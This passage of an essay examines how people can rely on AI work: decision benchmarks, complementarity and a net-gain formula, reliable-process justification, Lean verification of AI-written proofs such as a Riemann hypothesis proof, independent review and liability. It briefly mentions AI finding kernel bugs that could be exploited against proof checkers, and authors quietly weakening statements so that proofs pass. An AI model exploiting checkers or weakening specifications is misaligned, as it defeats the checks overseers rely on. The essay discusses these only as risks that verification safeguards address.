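Decision theorists reply that claims about good and bad decisions still need a benchmark. Hullman and colleagues argue that anyone who rejects expected utility as the standard should justify another one just as rigorously. Benk and Sokol would instead judge the process by whether the structure of the decision reflected the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable. They don't propose a way to measure either, so nobody could test a company's claim that its tool led to good reliance in this sense.

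But one of Hullman and colleagues' own examples shows how much a benchmark can leave out. Researchers show people an election forecast and ask whether they would vote, but in the experiment a vote costs nothing and doesn't affect the result, so neither answer is better. The researchers could create a benchmark by charging 25 cents to vote and explaining how they generate the result. But then nobody who understood the rules would vote, and the experiment would measure confusion instead of political engagement. Benk and Sokol make the same complaint about Guo and colleagues' measure, which they say works only once someone has defined the decision problem.

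They accept that calibration suits well-defined decisions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Their criticism applies to what to do about the tumour, which depends on what the patient wants. But if an AI helps the patient work out her goals and options, she still has to trust it. She has to decide whether to accept how it frames the problem, and mistakes in that framing are harder to see than a wrong diagnosis.

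### Justified belief in the whole process

An employer could also ignore trust and aim directly for complementarity. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) sorts the problems with this goal into four groups. No settled theory explains how a person's judgement and an AI's combine to produce complementarity. Researchers can detect it only afterwards, when they know the right answers, so the officer can't use it to decide what to do with the file in front of her. It is also a relative standard. If the officers are right 52% of the time, the model 53% and the two together 55%, they have achieved complementarity but are still barely better than a coin toss. Finally, any gain counts as a success, however small or expensive.

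To deal with the expense, Ferrario and colleagues calculate

net gain = Δ − λc.

Here Δ is the reduction in mistakes compared with the better of the two working alone, c is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest reduction per unit of cost that the organisation will accept. Suppose that in 1,000 applications the model alone makes 100 mistakes, the officers alone make 150, and together they make 80 but need 100 extra hours. Working together avoids 20 mistakes compared with the model alone, or 0.2 per extra hour. If the bank wants at least 0.5 per hour, it should let the model decide alone. Ferrario and colleagues expect high-risk institutions such as hospitals to set λ high because they treat the time spent as expensive. But mistakes in a hospital also do more harm, which is a reason to set λ low.

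Ferrario and colleagues propose to keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI work together reliably. They draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In their account, the process is a person and an AI working together under fixed rules, and a patient is justified in accepting the resulting diagnosis if that process is reliable. Other evidence of reliability includes the process's past results, whether it meets the scientific standards of the field, and whether the hospital trains its staff, monitors errors and controls software updates.

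In one of their examples, a forensic lab compares voices in robbery calls with voices in interviews with suspects. The examiner and a speaker-recognition tool usually agree, so combining them adds little accuracy, while each extra review takes scarce time and has to withstand questioning in court. The lab is still reliable because it uses the tool only on kinds of recording for which the tool has proved accurate, tests its examiners, has colleagues review their work and tracks software versions. A judge therefore has good reason to accept the lab's results without knowing how much the examiner trusts the tool.

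This approach suits judges, patients and other people who receive decisions that someone else made with AI. It helps the examiner less, because her own reliance on the tool is part of the process. If she began to accept every match the tool reported, the lab's past results would no longer be good evidence about its current ones. The judge therefore trusts the lab rather than the tool, but that trust is well placed only if the examiner keeps relying on the tool appropriately. The approach also needs a record of cases with known answers, which a developer lacks when an AI does work that nobody can judge.

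### Work that anyone can check

A supervisor doesn't need an opinion of the author if she can check the work itself easily and without error. With such a check, the loan officer would lose only the effort of checking, however often the model was wrong. If she always checks, even a badly mistaken view of the model can't lead her to accept wrong work.

Mathematicians now have a check that comes close to this. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this eases a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics and lets people who have never met work on the same proof.

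On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for human readers. The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They asked four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recommended for AI-written proofs.

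| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | It is part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checking programs accepted it, two of which come with a proof that they can't accept a false one |

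Nobody had to decide how far to trust Claude, because programs checked the proof. They worked on an exported copy, so even malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

Only the top row depends on people's understanding of what the words mean. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an example of how this can go wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If a statement's conditions contradict each other, for instance by requiring n to be both above and below 3, the statement is true whatever its conclusion, and the kernel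 will accept a short proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated using only definitions that were already in Mathlib, but other statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. To understand what it proves, a reader would need about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the catalogue. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works.

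Readers may also assume that a machine has checked more than it has. About 290 of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

A written argument can be wrong even when the accompanying formal proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

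Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The paper's bound on one function needs four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. This does not affect the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But someone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in their own work can't rely on the Lean code for it.

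People also have to trust the checking program. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Lean's developers responded by encouraging others to write independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one of the two that come with a proof of their own soundness. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker bug unless someone had asked it to.

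Formal proof used to be too slow for most purposes. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) compares the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 years of human work, with that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's AI produced in 11 days. AI is also making formal proof practical for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

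EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs cover only 239 points where test programs call the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of computer. They show only that the program will not crash or fail in certain other ways, so a library that returns a wrong answer could still pass. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is specifying what the software should do. They work for a company that sells verification, but the limits of Anthropic's proofs support their argument.

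The bank could use this method to prove that its software never lends more than a legal maximum. It can't prove that an applicant will repay, and it would struggle to define formally what makes a refusal letter clear and fair. The officer still has to judge outputs like these herself.

Even where the method applies, someone has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant, and researchers are trying to automate that too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) presents a tool for this but warns that uncritical use could introduce subtle errors into libraries that people later treat as true. A mathematician who uses the tool still needs calibrated trust, because she has to judge whether it is right about a particular statement, but she has far less to read than if she had to check the whole proof.

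### Making someone else responsible

People often rely on work they can't check because someone else has a duty to check it. One way to organise this is to have different people build and approve the work. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a project in which two reviewers other than the author must approve each formal statement before anyone writes a proof, so an impressive proof can't sway them. The project also records a digital fingerprint of the statement, which would reveal a later change. An author who gets stuck on a proof therefore can't quietly make the statement easier.

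If two reviewers each miss 20% of faulty statements and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. If they miss the same faults, 20% will. A second AI reviewer may therefore add less than a second person, because AI models can share blind spots, as Sonnet and Gemini did in the study by Shi and colleagues.

Reviewers can also trust an author too much. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, describes how Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publication. Such errors had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Having someone else approve the work does not always convince outsiders either. In 2021, a journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the *abc* conjecture. He was its chief editor, so a special committee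 decided without him. According to Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to the field, the mathematical community has still not accepted the proof.

An independent audit is more convincing if others can repeat it. For *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) compiled all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's code, ran several checkers on the proof and published the results. He ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose AI had helped find the proof. That connection would be a serious weakness if readers had to take his word for the outcome, but they can run the same checks themselves.

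Auditors of ordinary AI decisions usually have to check a sample. If an auditor finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen loan decisions, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the decisions are wrong. But if the system makes one disastrous decision in every 10,000, there is a 97% chance that her sample includes none of them. Her result is also an average, so the officer can't use it to decide which score to reject, and it goes out of date. Ferrario and colleagues recommend continued monitoring, incident reports and new tests after updates. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations would then pursue that one measure and neglect other signs of reliability.

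Liability makes someone pay for mistakes afterwards, so it requires no inspection in advance. If the developer of the loan model had to compensate the bank for defaults, it would have a strong reason to improve the model. But compensation also lowers the officer's threshold for accepting a score. With a loss of 30 on each default and 1 on each lost customer, her threshold was 96.8%. If the developer pays 21 of the 30, the bank's own loss is 9 and the threshold falls to 90%. If the developer pays all 30, the threshold is zero, and the bank does best by accepting every score without reading it. The bank then has little reason to find out how often the model is wrong, so that task falls to the developer, who now pays for the defaults.

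Liability also works only for losses that someone can trace and that money can repair. A patient whose cancer the hospital missed may get compensation, but too late to prevent the harm. An applicant whom the bank wrongly turned down may never learn of the mistake.

With good institutions, a patient or a borrower can rely on a decision without judging the AI behind it, because they trust the hospital, the auditor or the court instead. The people inside those institutions can't do the same. An auditor, for example, has to be able to tell right decisions from wrong ones to count the AI's errors. If she can't evaluate its work directly, she has to rely on indirect signs of quality, just like the raters whose approval trains the model.
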